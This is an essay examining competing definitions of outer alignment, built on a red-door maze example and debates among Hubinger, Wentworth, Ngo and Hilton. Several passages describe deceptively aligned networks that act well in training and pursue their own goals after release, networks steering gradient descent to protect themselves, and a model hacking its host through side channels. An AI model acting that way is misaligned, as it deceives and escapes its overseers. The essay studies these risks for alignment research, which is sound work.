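# Should the definition of outer alignment include the training data and the prior?

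## The parts of a training process and the three definitions in dispute

Outer alignment is a concept in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most AI systems learn by adjusting themselves to score well on an objective, and outer alignment usually means that this objective matches what the designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term and its counterpart, inner alignment, which concerns the goals a system acquires during training. Alignment researchers have since disagreed about how much outer alignment covers. Some think the definition should include the training data, because an objective is not definite until one specifies which situations it scores. Some would also include the learner's prior, its built-in preference for certain models over others. Others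 apply the term only to the scoring rule and want a separate name for failures in unfamiliar situations.

### One training run

The introduction to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a program that detects the wake word "Alexa". Nobody knows how to write a rule that turns raw audio, roughly 44,000 measurements a second, into a "yes" or a "no". So the programmers collect many audio snippets, label each one, and write a flexible program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the program is useless at first. A training algorithm then takes a few labelled snippets, checks how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, adjusts the parameters to lower the error, and repeats this until the program works.

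The training objective is the rule that turns the program's answers into a score. It is also called a loss function (lower is better) or, for agents that learn by acting, a reward function (higher is better). The snippets are the data, but the particular snippets matter less to the dispute over definitions than the training distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which different inputs or situations come up during training. The architecture, meaning the layout of the program, determines the space of possible models, which contains every input-output rule that some setting of the parameters can produce. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

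Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, write the standard goal of learning as finding a model $h$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss function, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the examples $x$ come, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that distribution. The value depends on both $\ell$ and $\mathcal{D}$. The textbook notes that during optimisation one treats the loss as a function of the parameters and the dataset as a constant. This is probably why people say "the objective" when they mean $\ell$ alone, even though $\mathcal{D}$ is also in the formula.

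The formula does not include the prior, which is a preference among models that the learner has before it sees any data. Many models can reach the same low loss, and the prior helps determine which one training produces. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a small example, in which a high-degree polynomial is fitted to data points that lie on a straight line. Many choices of coefficients give a curve that passes exactly through every point, including curves that swing widely in between. If the loss also includes a penalty on the squared coefficients that is steeper for higher powers of $x$, the straight line has the lowest loss, because it fits as well as the other curves and has the smallest penalty. The penalty expresses a prior that favors simpler polynomials.

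In neural networks, most of the prior is implicit. For *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), researchers trained 5,000 small networks to perfect accuracy on a training set and recorded which functions they learned. This approximates the posterior, the learner's preference among models once it has seen the data. Because all the networks fitted the training set perfectly, any preference among the functions must come from the prior. With common settings, highly complex functions were far rarer than simple ones, although no one had written a penalty for complexity. The optimiser also contributes. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used each of three optimisers to train a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. The network trained with the Shampoo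 optimiser forgot less of the earlier versions and stored what it had learned in fewer dimensions, even when it started from the same parameters as the others. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial data, the optimiser can determine which function a network learns even when the test errors are statistically indistinguishable.

A designer directly chooses the objective, the data, the architecture and the optimiser, but not the trained model. The prior mostly follows from the architecture, the optimiser and how the program draws its starting parameters, and is a direct choice only where someone writes a penalty like Wilson's. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares AI engineers to industrial chemists. The engineers control the ingredients and conditions and can reach a target loss, but unlike chemists they do not know the exact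 properties of the product in advance.

### Outer and inner alignment as the 2019 paper introduced them

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a trained network might itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that do well by some goal represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the person who designed it did the searching. A network that plans its moves by looking ahead would qualify.

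If training produces such a network, the process contains two optimisers. The learning algorithm is the base optimiser, and its loss or reward is the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and its goal is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective themselves or train a model to supply it. They have no such control over the mesa-objective, which is whatever goal happened to yield good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues loosely compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced brains that care about food, company and mating.

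There can therefore be two gaps between what the programmers want and what the network pursues. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In this strict sense, inner alignment doesn't apply to a network that runs on reflexes, which has no mesa-objective. Many later writers use a wider sense, in which inner alignment means that the trained model behaves well by the standard of the training objective, whatever goes on inside it.

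The definitions make the place of the data in this scheme look clearer than it is. When Hubinger and colleagues ask what makes mesa-optimisers likely, they group the training distribution with the base objective as "the task", and the learning algorithm with the architecture. Yet their definition of outer alignment refers only to the base objective. Later in the paper, they include training data too limited to determine the intended goal among the causes of inner misalignment.

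### The red-door maze

The paper's toy example shows why this matters. Designers train an agent to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red, and reward it for reaching a door. They then put it in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to a blue door or to a red object, and it may reach the red object as skilfully as it reached doors in training.

Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued for counting the training data as part of the objective, and in the discussion under that post one commenter reworked the maze. The doors became exit doors, and the commenter compared two rewards that a designer might have written:

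- $R_{\text{exit}}$ pays 1 if the agent reaches the exit door and 0 otherwise.
- $R_{\text{red}}$ pays 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in the training mazes the exit door is the only red thing. Then every path that ends at the exit ends at something red, and every path that ends at something red ends at the exit. The two rewards agree on each path through each training maze, so their averages agree as well. Write $\pi$ for a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its moves, and $m$ for a maze:

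$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}[R_{\text{exit}}(\pi,m)] = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}[R_{\text{red}}(\pi,m)] \quad\text{for every } \pi$$

The two rewards have the same best policy, and each worse policy also scores the same under both, so the optimiser receives the same numbers at every step of training. Two runs, one on each reward, will therefore end with identical networks if they start from the same parameters and use the same mazes and random draws.

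The rewards differ only in the new mazes. The table gives the scores of two competent agents, one that always heads for the exit and one that always heads for something red, assuming that a maze ends when the agent reaches its target.

| Agent | Red-door mazes, exit reward | Red-door mazes, red reward | Blue-door mazes, exit reward | Blue-door mazes, red reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the exit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
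| Heads for red things | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Stranger agents also get a perfect score in training, such as one that walks to the exit whenever the exit is red and stands still in every other maze.

### Three definitions, one failure

Say that the designers wrote $R_{\text{exit}}$, trained on red doors, and got an agent that heads for red things.

Under the **objective-only definition**, outer alignment is a property of the loss or reward function alone. $R_{\text{exit}}$ is outer aligned because an agent that maximised it in every maze would do what the designers want. Hubinger's 2020 definition is of this kind, since it assumes unlimited data. The maze failure is then an inner alignment failure or, for those who reserve that term for mesa-optimisers, possibly a robustness failure. If the designers had written $R_{\text{red}}$, it would have been an outer alignment failure.

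Under the **data-inclusive definition**, outer alignment is a property of the objective together with the training distribution. An agent that heads for red things gets the top score on these mazes but is not what the designers want, so the specification was wrong with either reward. Adding mazes with blue doors and stray red objects would fix the specification if the reward is $R_{\text{exit}}$, and would reveal the flaw in the reward if it is $R_{\text{red}}$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take a similar view, though they describe the problem as a gap between a true objective and a proxy. Their example is a cow detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It comes to rely on the grass and misses cows on sand. The loss function may have been right, and they conclude that a proxy for learning "specifies both a loss function and a data distribution".

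Under the **prior-inclusive definition**, outer alignment is a property of the objective, the training distribution and the prior together. Whether the maze specification passes now depends on the learner. For an idealised learner that weighs each model by its prior probability and its fit to the data, two models that fit equally well keep the odds they started with:

$$\frac{P(\text{exit-seeker}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{red-seeker}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{exit-seeker})}{P(\text{red-seeker})}$$

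Red-door mazes may be good enough if the network learns the shape of a doorway more easily than its colour. If it learns colour more easily, they are not good enough, and the designers' mistake was to combine this network with these mazes.

Under the objective-only definition, one of the identical runs is outer aligned and the other is not, although both end in the same network. This is a mild objection to the definition. A defender can reply that outer alignment concerns what the designer asked for, not the network that training produces. Two designers who write $R_{\text{exit}}$ and $R_{\text{red}}$ have asked for different things, and the difference will show as soon as either adds a blue door. The data-inclusive definition treats the two runs alike, but it implies that the specification was wrong even for the designer who wrote exactly the right reward.

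### Where a reference page draws the line

LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this argument, has a wiki entry on outer alignment. The current version describes the problem as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. A note adds that this is the narrow technical sense of "selecting a reward function", and that "wisely choosing a training target" is a separate issue. The entry does not make clear whether a "training target" includes the choice of training data. An earlier version of the note gave the narrow technical sense as "defining a training set" that would get the model to behave as its designers believe they want. Because editors have changed the definition from one about data to one about rewards, the entry is a reasonable guide to the objective-only usage but poor evidence that this usage is standard.

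### What depends on the choice

The choice of definition affects who is responsible for a failure. Under the objective-only definition, the person who writes the reward has finished once the reward is right, and the red-seeking agent is a problem for whoever works on generalisation. Under the data-inclusive definition, whoever specified the task should have thought of blue doors. This matters more if Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are right that most current alignment techniques work by shaping the training data. These techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the developers train the model towards the preferred ones. In this case, though, it is hard to separate the data from the objective, because developers commonly use the comparisons to train a reward model.

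The definitions also differ in what a proof of outer alignment would guarantee. A proof that $R_{\text{exit}}$ is outer aligned in the objective-only sense would cover an agent that does as well as possible by $R_{\text{exit}}$ in every maze, including those with blue doors. The designers would need a further argument about generalisation to conclude anything about the agent they actually trained in the red-door mazes.

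A proof of outer alignment in the data-inclusive sense would cover every policy with a top score in training. If the optimiser does find one of these policies, the deployed agent is safe with no further argument. But the proof is hard to get, because it fails if even one policy gets a top score in training and misbehaves later, as does the agent that stands still when there is no red exit. The prior-inclusive definition allows a proof to exclude such policies if the learner would practically never produce them. That proof needs a usable description of a real network's prior, which evidence from Pascanu and colleagues suggests can change with the optimiser.

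## The argument that training data is part of the objective

The case for the data-inclusive definition comes mainly from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, he tried to prove from a definition Hubinger had given that many of the failures people call inner are really outer. He did not set out to propose a new definition.

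### The two-case proof

Developers can measure performance in training but care about performance in deployment, so Wentworth treats training performance as a proxy for deployment performance. He considers outer alignment to have failed if even one possible system does well in training and badly in deployment.

He then states the argument for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The optimal policy is

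$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the sum is the total reward over a run, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training distribution. The $\arg\max$ is the policy with the highest average. Hubinger had described outer alignment as the condition that $\pi^*$ is aligned with the designers' true goals.

Now suppose that training produces a policy $\pi$ that works against those goals, perhaps because it contains a mesa-optimiser with a goal of its own. There are two possibilities:

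- **$\pi$ is optimal.** Then a policy with the top training score is misaligned, so outer alignment has failed.
- **$\pi$ is not optimal.** Then some other policy would have scored higher, and the optimiser failed to find it.

So if outer alignment holds, a misaligned result can only come from imperfect optimisation. The proof doesn't depend on how $\pi$ works internally, so it applies both to a network that plans and to one that responds to inputs without planning.

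If $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training distribution, misbehavior in a new kind of situation doesn't affect the average, so a policy can be optimal and still fail in deployment. Hubinger replied that he had meant an average over all data, including deployment data, in which case Wentworth's conclusion about new situations doesn't follow.

### Evolution as an optimiser

Like Hubinger and colleagues, Wentworth compares training to evolution. A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread poorly on the mainland. A virus does no planning, so a mesa-optimiser can't be the cause. Reproductive fitness on the island was a poor proxy for fitness elsewhere, which Wentworth calls an outer alignment failure.

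Wentworth says the same of contraception. A desire for birth control pills did not reduce reproduction among human ancestors, because there were no pills, so even perfect selection would not have removed it. The desire began to reduce reproduction only when the environment changed. Masturbation, however, was always possible, and Wentworth assumes that it wasted a little reproductive effort even in the ancestral environment. Perfect selection for ancestral fitness would probably have removed it, so he counts it as a true inner failure.

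The test in each case is whether the flaw would survive perfect optimisation in the training environment. The biology behind Wentworth's example is less certain than the test. One commenter, who admitted to guessing, suggested that masturbation may have had no reproductive downside, since old sperm cells would have died anyway. If so, it would be compatible with the ancestral optimum, and Wentworth would need a different example.

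### What remains of inner alignment

One of Wentworth's two corollaries is that, given perfect optimisation, deceptive alignment is always a failure of the specification. A deceptively aligned network recognises that it is in training, behaves well until its developers release it, and then pursues its own goal. If the objective gives such a network the top training score, it rewards something its designers would never want, and Wentworth calls this an outer failure. If the network does not get the top score, a perfect optimiser would have rejected it.

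The other corollary is that mesa-optimisers are a distinct problem only where they exploit an imperfect search. Developers use gradient descent, which improves one network by small steps instead of checking every possible network and keeping the best. In principle, a network could influence those steps to protect itself. Similarly, a gene variant that biases which genes an organism passes on can persist even if it makes the organism somewhat less fit. Wentworth concludes that inner alignment is easy in concept, since one "just" has to optimise fully, but possibly very hard in practice.

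In a follow-up, *Confucianism in AI Alignment* (2020), he compares the situation to a company that chooses managers with a test that candidates can game. Even if all the candidates are honest, some will have habits that happen to suit the test's loopholes, and the company will promote them. In the same way, if a scheming network can exploit a weakness in the training objective, a network with no goals might exploit it by accident. The objective would reward both equally, so removing the schemers would not fix the objective.

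Wentworth acknowledges two reasons to worry about mesa-optimisers in particular, both of which depend on imperfect search. Mesa-optimisers might occupy more of the parameter space than networks that misbehave by accident, so training would find them more often, though he wrote that nobody really knew how to tell how much of the space they occupy. They might also behave worse on average.

### Every optimal policy

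The red-door maze has many optimal policies, including both the exit-seeker and the red-seeker, although the notation $\pi^*$ suggests there is only one. "The optimal policy is aligned" could therefore mean that some optimal policy is aligned or that all of them are.

The proof works only if outer alignment requires every optimal policy to be aligned. Suppose training produces the red-seeker, which is optimal but misbehaves when the doors are blue. If outer alignment required only one optimal policy to be aligned, the exit-seeker would satisfy the requirement, and the red-seeker's failure would not show that outer alignment had failed. In *Confucianism in AI Alignment*, Wentworth explicitly accepts the stronger reading, writing that outer alignment "contains an implicit 'for all' quantifier".

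This is a severe requirement. Any policy with a top training score could be altered to do something disastrous in just one situation that occurs in deployment but never in training. Its training score would stay the same, so the altered policy would also be optimal. If deployment contains even one new situation in which a disastrous action is possible, and the altered policy is among the candidates, no reward function can meet the requirement.

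A commenter on the follow-up made a similar point about self-driving cars. In the example, a driving simulator looks real to most people, although its water drops are perfectly spherical and its snow falls without turbulence. Some possible policy drives well in the simulator and causes accidents on real roads. The commenter concluded that the design must favour some policies over others without help from the data. A comment under the original post gives an example with an even smaller difference between training and deployment. If every training input carries a 0 and every deployment input carries a 1, outer alignment fails, because a policy could behave well when it sees a 0 and badly when it sees a 1.

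The other half of the proof, which covers policies that are not optimal, also has a problem. Suppose the red-seeker gets stuck in one training maze out of a thousand. It is no longer optimal, so under the proof its trips to red objects in blue-door mazes count as a failure of the optimiser. But more training might just produce a red-seeker that never gets stuck.

Engineers also don't always want the model with the best training score. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made this point when Wentworth later restated his view in a comment on Demski's post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). With early stopping, for example, engineers end training before the loss is as low as it could go, because they expect the model to do better on new data. It would be odd to call this a failure to optimise when they do it on purpose.

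Wentworth's informal wording handles these cases better than his proof does. It covers every system that performs *well* in training, so a red-seeker that scores 0.999 still counts against the specification. But this makes the requirement even stricter, since one misaligned policy with a near-optimal score is now enough to violate it.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, who wrote the essay series *AGI safety from first principles*, objected in the comments that this definition covers almost every failure. Training environments never match deployment exactly, and nobody can simulate every dangerous behaviour beforehand. Any failure that first appears in deployment would therefore count as outer misalignment, "which in practice will make every problem an outer misalignment problem". Ngo thought that failures seen during training would probably count too, because if the optimiser didn't remove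 them, they must have been too rare in the data, which is also a fault in the training distribution.

He also doubted that many failures would still count as inner alignment failures. Masturbation would, because it was possible in the ancestral environment as well as the modern one. But in almost all plausible AI threats, the system gains access to capabilities it did not have in training. That makes them more like contraception, which was not available in the ancestral environment.

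Wentworth answered that the environments need not be identical, but the training procedure has to be robust to the shifts that matter. He thought this was possible and cited causal structure learning, a family of methods that try to learn what causes what rather than which things occur together.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the standard is impossible to meet, but it changes what the standard applies to. Causal structure learning can help only if it makes the altered policies from the previous section impossible or keeps training from choosing them. *Confucianism in AI Alignment* has a similar qualification, that the training goal should at least be secure against anything "in the parameter space". Whether a specification passes then depends on the architecture as well as the reward and the data, and Wentworth later added the prior to his definition. His answer doesn't resolve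 Ngo's complaint that the category is too broad.

Ngo preferred what he called the conventional view, which sorts bad behaviour into three kinds:

- It is an outer alignment problem if the training reward, or a natural generalisation of it, would have rewarded the behaviour highly.
- It is an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimiser deliberately chose the behaviour to further its own goals.
- Otherwise it is a robustness problem and not an alignment problem.

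Wentworth tried to apply his proof to these definitions too. He argued that either the training reward favoured the bad behaviour, so outer alignment failed, or it did not, so the training process failed to optimise. The red-door maze is a counterexample. Under $R_{\text{exit}}$, walking to a red object in a blue-door maze earns 0, so the reward does not favour it. But the optimiser did not fail either, because the red-seeker has a perfect score on every training maze. Wentworth's two cases cover every possibility for a whole policy scored on the training distribution, but not for a single behaviour that never came up in training.

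Ngo also argued from common usage. He quoted Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper, who had all discussed mesa-optimisers that do well on the training distribution. Christiano and Hubinger had explicitly described inner misalignment as such a system behaving differently in new situations. Usage has stayed closer to Ngo's view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger describes inner alignment as "the problem of ensuring models don't generalize in misaligned ways".

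Wentworth said that he was not arguing about words, and that one could replace "inner alignment" with "silly beans" without affecting the proof. He is right about the logic, but the label "outer alignment" in his conclusion depends on a definition, and Hubinger rejected Wentworth's reading of that definition.

### The amended formula

After this exchange Wentworth added an update to his post. He granted that one could reasonably separate generalisation from outer alignment, although he found the resulting names misleading, and he restated his argument in those terms:

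$$\text{outer alignment}+\text{no generalisation error}+\text{full optimisation}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{alignment}$$

Outer alignment here is about how the reward would score policies in deployment. If there is no generalisation error, policies that do well in training also do well in deployment.

Unlike Wentworth's original definition, the formula classifies the red-seeker's failure differently for the two rewards in the maze. With $R_{\text{exit}}$, the failure is a generalisation error. With $R_{\text{red}}$, the red-seeker generalises perfectly as measured by the reward, but the reward is wrong.

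Wentworth kept his main claim that mesa-optimisers are a problem in their own right only to the extent that they exploit flaws in the search. He argued that designers have to deal with bad objectives and generalisation errors whether or not a mesa-optimiser exists. Hubinger agreed that generalisation errors can occur without a mesa-optimiser, but he denied ever taking mesa-optimisers out of inner alignment. He also said that outer and inner alignment together don't cover every alignment problem.

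Whether Wentworth's claim is useful in practice depends on whether the same remedies work with and without a mesa-optimiser. Developers often deal with generalisation errors by testing a system on new inputs and training it on the ones it gets wrong. This may not work on a deceptive network, which would behave well on any input it recognised as a test. A commenter on *Confucianism in AI Alignment* made the related point that the misbehaviour happens on examples nobody checks, so asking for a better objective may amount to asking for more checks or more representative examples. Wentworth can reply that a network with no goals might misbehave on exactly the same inputs, but that would be a coincidence, whereas a deceptive network would have a reason to do it. His remarks about parameter space are compatible with treating deception as a special danger.

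### Whether one aligned policy is enough

The commenter who reworked the maze objected to Wentworth's requirement that all optimal policies be aligned. The commenter wrote that objectives that meet this requirement are "pretty much impossible" to get, but that designers can find objectives for which *some* aligned models are optimal. When one of these objectives produces a bad model, designers know to change the data and not the reward.

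$R_{\text{exit}}$ meets this weaker requirement in the red-door mazes, but so does $R_{\text{red}}$, because the two rewards agree there. The commenter wanted to call $R_{\text{red}}$ an outer failure, but that depends on how it would score an agent in the blue-door mazes, which can't be determined from the training data.

Jacob Hilton (2022) gives a formulation that also starts from a single aligned policy. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* frames outer alignment as a problem of data quality: it is solved if the training data "correctly favors aligned behavior over unaligned behavior". When a commenter asked what this meant, Hilton made it more precise. In reinforcement learning, outer alignment means that there is an aligned policy that gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average training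 reward and $A$ for the set of aligned policies:

$$\text{there is a } \pi\in A \text{ such that } J(\pi)>J(\pi') \text{ for every } \pi'\notin A$$

If a top score exists, Hilton's condition is equivalent to Wentworth's requirement at the exact optimum, although it looks much weaker because it requires only one good policy. If an aligned policy beats every unaligned one, no unaligned policy can have the top score, so every optimal policy is aligned. Conversely, if every optimal policy is aligned, any one of them beats all the unaligned policies. A tie for the top score between an aligned and an unaligned policy therefore violates Hilton's condition, and the red-door mazes produce such a tie.

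Only Wentworth's informal version is stronger than Hilton's condition, because it also excludes misaligned policies that score just below the top. The two differ when one training maze in a thousand has a blue door. In the table below, a policy is aligned if it reaches the exit in every maze it will face in deployment. All of those mazes are among the blue-door mazes in training. A high score is 0.999 or more.

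| Reward and training mazes | All high-scoring policies aligned (Wentworth's informal version) | All optimal policies aligned (Wentworth's proof, Hilton) | Some optimal policy aligned (maze commenter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit reward, red doors only | No | No | Yes |
| Red reward, red doors only | No | No | Yes |
| Exit reward, 1 in 1,000 blue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red reward, 1 in 1,000 blue | No | No | No |

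With the exit reward and a few blue doors, Hilton's condition holds, and a perfect optimiser would produce an aligned agent. But the red-seeker still scores 0.999, and a real optimiser might well produce it instead. Ngo described this situation when he said that a problem could appear in training too rarely for the optimiser to remove it.

The meaning of "aligned" also affects what Hilton's condition guarantees. If it includes behaviour in deployment, the condition fails whenever deployment contains something new and the learner could represent a policy that goes wrong there. If it includes only behaviour on the training distribution, designers can hope to meet the condition, but meeting it gives them no assurance about blue doors. Hilton probably had the narrower sense in mind, since he agreed that data quality does not guarantee robustness and treated robustness as a separate part of alignment.

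Even in the narrower sense, the condition covers a kind of failure that the maze example doesn't show. People sometimes have to rate answers too difficult for them to evaluate. If they prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one, a policy that deceives them earns more reward than an honest policy, and this can happen without distribution shift. Hilton expects such errors to get worse as models become more capable. He adds that ordinary mistakes in data collection could also be catastrophic, even if the alignment method were perfect in theory.

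One critic in the comments rejected the framing, writing that perfect data might align a badly designed system, but so might the right cosmic rays hitting its processor. The critic argued that a real solution has to work with data people can obtain, so the data and the architecture have to be chosen together. Hilton replied that several serious proposals use generic objectives such as reinforcement learning and would not work without good enough data. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. This is a fair reason to pay attention to data quality, but the data in the red-door example is missing a kind of maze and has no errors to fix.

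## Defining outer alignment by the objective alone

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. Hubinger used this idealisation because he wanted to judge a loss or reward function on its own, before anyone has chosen a dataset or network. He never accepted that gaps in the training data could make an objective outer misaligned.

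To decide whether an agent is intent aligned, one infers a goal from its behaviour and imagines an agent that pursues this goal without mistakes. If the imagined agent would do nothing that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic, the real agent is intent aligned, even if it makes mistakes. Hubinger gives the example of an objective that rewards making paperclips, which fails because no amount of data would make a perfect paperclip maximiser good to have.

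Hubinger gave a plainer version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), where the test is whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the given loss or reward. The two versions are close but not equivalent. A model can be optimal without trying to be, as when an agent gets out of simple mazes by always following the left-hand wall. A model that tries to raise its score may also tamper with whatever computes the score, which is different from giving the best answer to each question. Most of the later debate concerned the version about optimal models.

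### What the limit removes

An earlier post by Hubinger has a more formal version. Let $L(M)$ be the loss of a model $M$, where $M$ can be any function from inputs to outputs. The loss is outer aligned at optimum if the following holds for every model $M^*$:

$$L(M^*)=\min_{M}L(M)\;\Rightarrow\;M^*\text{ is trying to do what the designers want}$$

With perfect training, outer alignment doesn't depend on whether gradient descent would find a good model, and with infinite data it doesn't depend on gaps in the data. In the maze example, the data would include blue doors and stray red objects, so $R_{\text{exit}}$ would break the tie between the red-seeker and the exit-seeker. The prior would also matter less, because fewer models would remain tied.

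Hubinger accepted that a trained model's safety depends on the loss, the architecture and the learner's inductive biases together, and he asked in what sense it was reasonable to consider the loss alone. One answer was that loss functions outlast architectures. Image classification, for example, was still a useful task after researchers had replaced the plain networks that first did it well. His other answer concerned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. If a loss is aligned at its optimum, optimising it harder at least pushes towards something good. He granted that things can go wrong before the optimum is reached, and that no practical system reaches it.

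The definition also lets people analyse a training method without knowing how training will go. Hubinger applied it to imitative amplification, in which developers train a model to copy a human who can consult the model. A perfect copy would behave like a large tree of humans consulting one another, and people can at least discuss whether such a tree would be safe. He thought that nobody knew what perfect play in debate looks like, so it was hard to tell whether debate's objective meets the definition.

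His usage was sometimes broader. In the comments on that earlier post, he listed "objective/loss function/environment" under outer alignment, and architecture, inductive biases and optimisation under inner alignment. He was answering a question about security holes that let a model tamper with its own reward, so "environment" may have meant only the machinery that produces the reward. But the comment could also be read as including the training environment.

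### Deception and side channels

Under Hubinger's definition, deceptive alignment is never an outer alignment failure, the reverse of Wentworth's conclusion. In the limit, the data includes the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves. If the objective penalises the misbehaviour, the deceptive model scores worse than an honest model that gives the same answers everywhere else. The deceptive model is therefore not optimal, and the definition concerns only optimal models. Hubinger classifies deception as an inner alignment problem, or as a wider robustness problem if the deceiver is not a mesa-optimiser.

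The argument depends on the objective penalizing the betrayal. If the objective scores betrayal as highly as good behavior, a treacherous model can be optimal, and the objective is not outer aligned. In that case, the designers' mistake was to reward the wrong thing, and a model that misbehaved openly would have got the same score.

One commenter thought that no loss function could meet this definition. A model might answer every question correctly and, while computing one of the answers, break into the computer it runs on. A loss that depends only on the answers would be the same for this model as for a harmless one. Hubinger replied that one can define the model's output to include everything it does, through any channel. This works in principle, but it makes the definition harder to meet, because the loss must then also penalise what the model does through channels other than its answers.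 Most losses in ordinary use depend only on the answer.

### Infinite data from which distribution

Wentworth pointed out that even an infinite amount of data can come entirely from the training distribution. The two seekers would still be tied after a trillion red-door mazes. Bad behaviour that does appear in training may be rare there but common in deployment.

Hubinger replied to Wentworth that he meant to include deployment data, but a reader of his own post still asked which distribution the infinite data came from. He added a footnote to *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, explaining that the model should have "optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". For reinforcement learning, he instead required the optimal policy for the environment that the agent actually meets, which he described as a Markov decision process. Such a process consists of a set of states, the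 available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward.

Ngo thought that something was still missing, because a model encounters only a finite number of inputs and could satisfy the footnote by memorising the right answer to each. He assumed that Hubinger meant every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger declined the change because "could" was stronger than he needed and harder to define. He required only the best answer to every input that the model is ever actually given. Another commenter restated Ngo's point as a dilemma, arguing that memorising is always one way to get a perfect loss on a finite set. If a model that memorises is never intent aligned, then every objective has an optimal model that is not intent aligned, and no objective can be outer aligned.

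The dilemma is less damaging than it looks. A lookup table that has the right answer to every input it will ever get, in training or deployment, never does anything wrong. But we have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and behaviour on a finite list of inputs fits many goals. Suppose the exit is the only red thing in every maze ever built. The red-seeker and the exit-seeker will then always both be optimal, but only the exit-seeker has the intended goal. On a strict reading, $R_{\text{exit}}$ is not outer aligned, although nothing bad will ever happen. A deceptive model that waits for a signal that never comes is also optimal on every input it gets, so Hubinger's claim about deception covers only betrayals that take place.

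A later review of the post makes a related complaint. The reviewer found it far from clear what it means to infer a goal perfectly from behaviour, and wanted the definitions written in mathematical notation and worked out for at least one very simple toy model.

The discussion also covered what "the environment actually met" means for a system in the real world, which changes over time. Hubinger said he meant the deployment environment, and that change was no obstacle because one can treat whatever is changing as part of the state. He was more worried that the reward "might not really be well-defined over the whole world", in which case, he wrote, outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

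This can easily happen with $R_{\text{exit}}$, which rewards reaching "the exit door". That phrase is clear in a maze with one exit door, but in a warehouse with six doors and a loading bay, it does not determine which of them is the exit. Hubinger's concession matters because the scenarios that worry people most involve systems acting far outside the settings for which their designers wrote the reward.

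### The same scan in two hospitals

If the data come from both training and deployment, someone has to decide the proportions. Wentworth observed that the training share could be 25% or 98%, and that the optimal model could be different in each case. One could collect infinitely many examples from both sources while the deployment share shrinks towards zero. The optimal model would then be the one that does best on the training distribution alone.

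Hubinger thought this was a problem only for reinforcement learning, where a policy can give up some reward in rare situations to gain more in common ones. In supervised learning each example has a label, and he argued that a perfect loss requires the right answer on every example, however rare.

Wentworth replied that this holds only if identical inputs always have identical labels. His example was a system that predicts from an MRI scan whether a patient has cancer. The scans are so detailed that the same one will probably never occur twice in a real dataset, so a model can get every training example right. But in infinite data, scans would repeat, sometimes with different labels, because a scan does not contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. The best a model could do is give the answer that is right more often for each scan.

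Some made-up numbers show what follows. Suppose that a particular scan means cancer in 30% of training cases and 60% of deployment cases, perhaps because the second hospital sees sicker patients, and that the scan is equally common in both. If a share $\alpha$ of the pooled data comes from training, then

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{scan})=0.3\,\alpha+0.6\,(1-\alpha)=0.6-0.3\,\alpha$$

With a loss that counts both kinds of error equally, the best answer changes when the training share passes one third:

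| Training share of the pool | Chance of cancer given the scan | Best answer | Error rate for this scan in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Cancer | 40% |
| 25% | 52.5% | Cancer | 40% |
| 98% | 30.6% | No cancer | 60% |
| 100% | 30% | No cancer | 60% |

Letting the model report a probability doesn't help. Under the usual losses, the best report is the pooled figure, and neither 52.5% nor 30.6% is the 60% that a doctor in the second hospital needs. The frequency of the scan also matters. In an even mix, the pooled chance is 45%, so the best answer is "no cancer". If the scan were three times as common in deployment as in training, the same even mix would give 52.5%, and the best answer would be "cancer".

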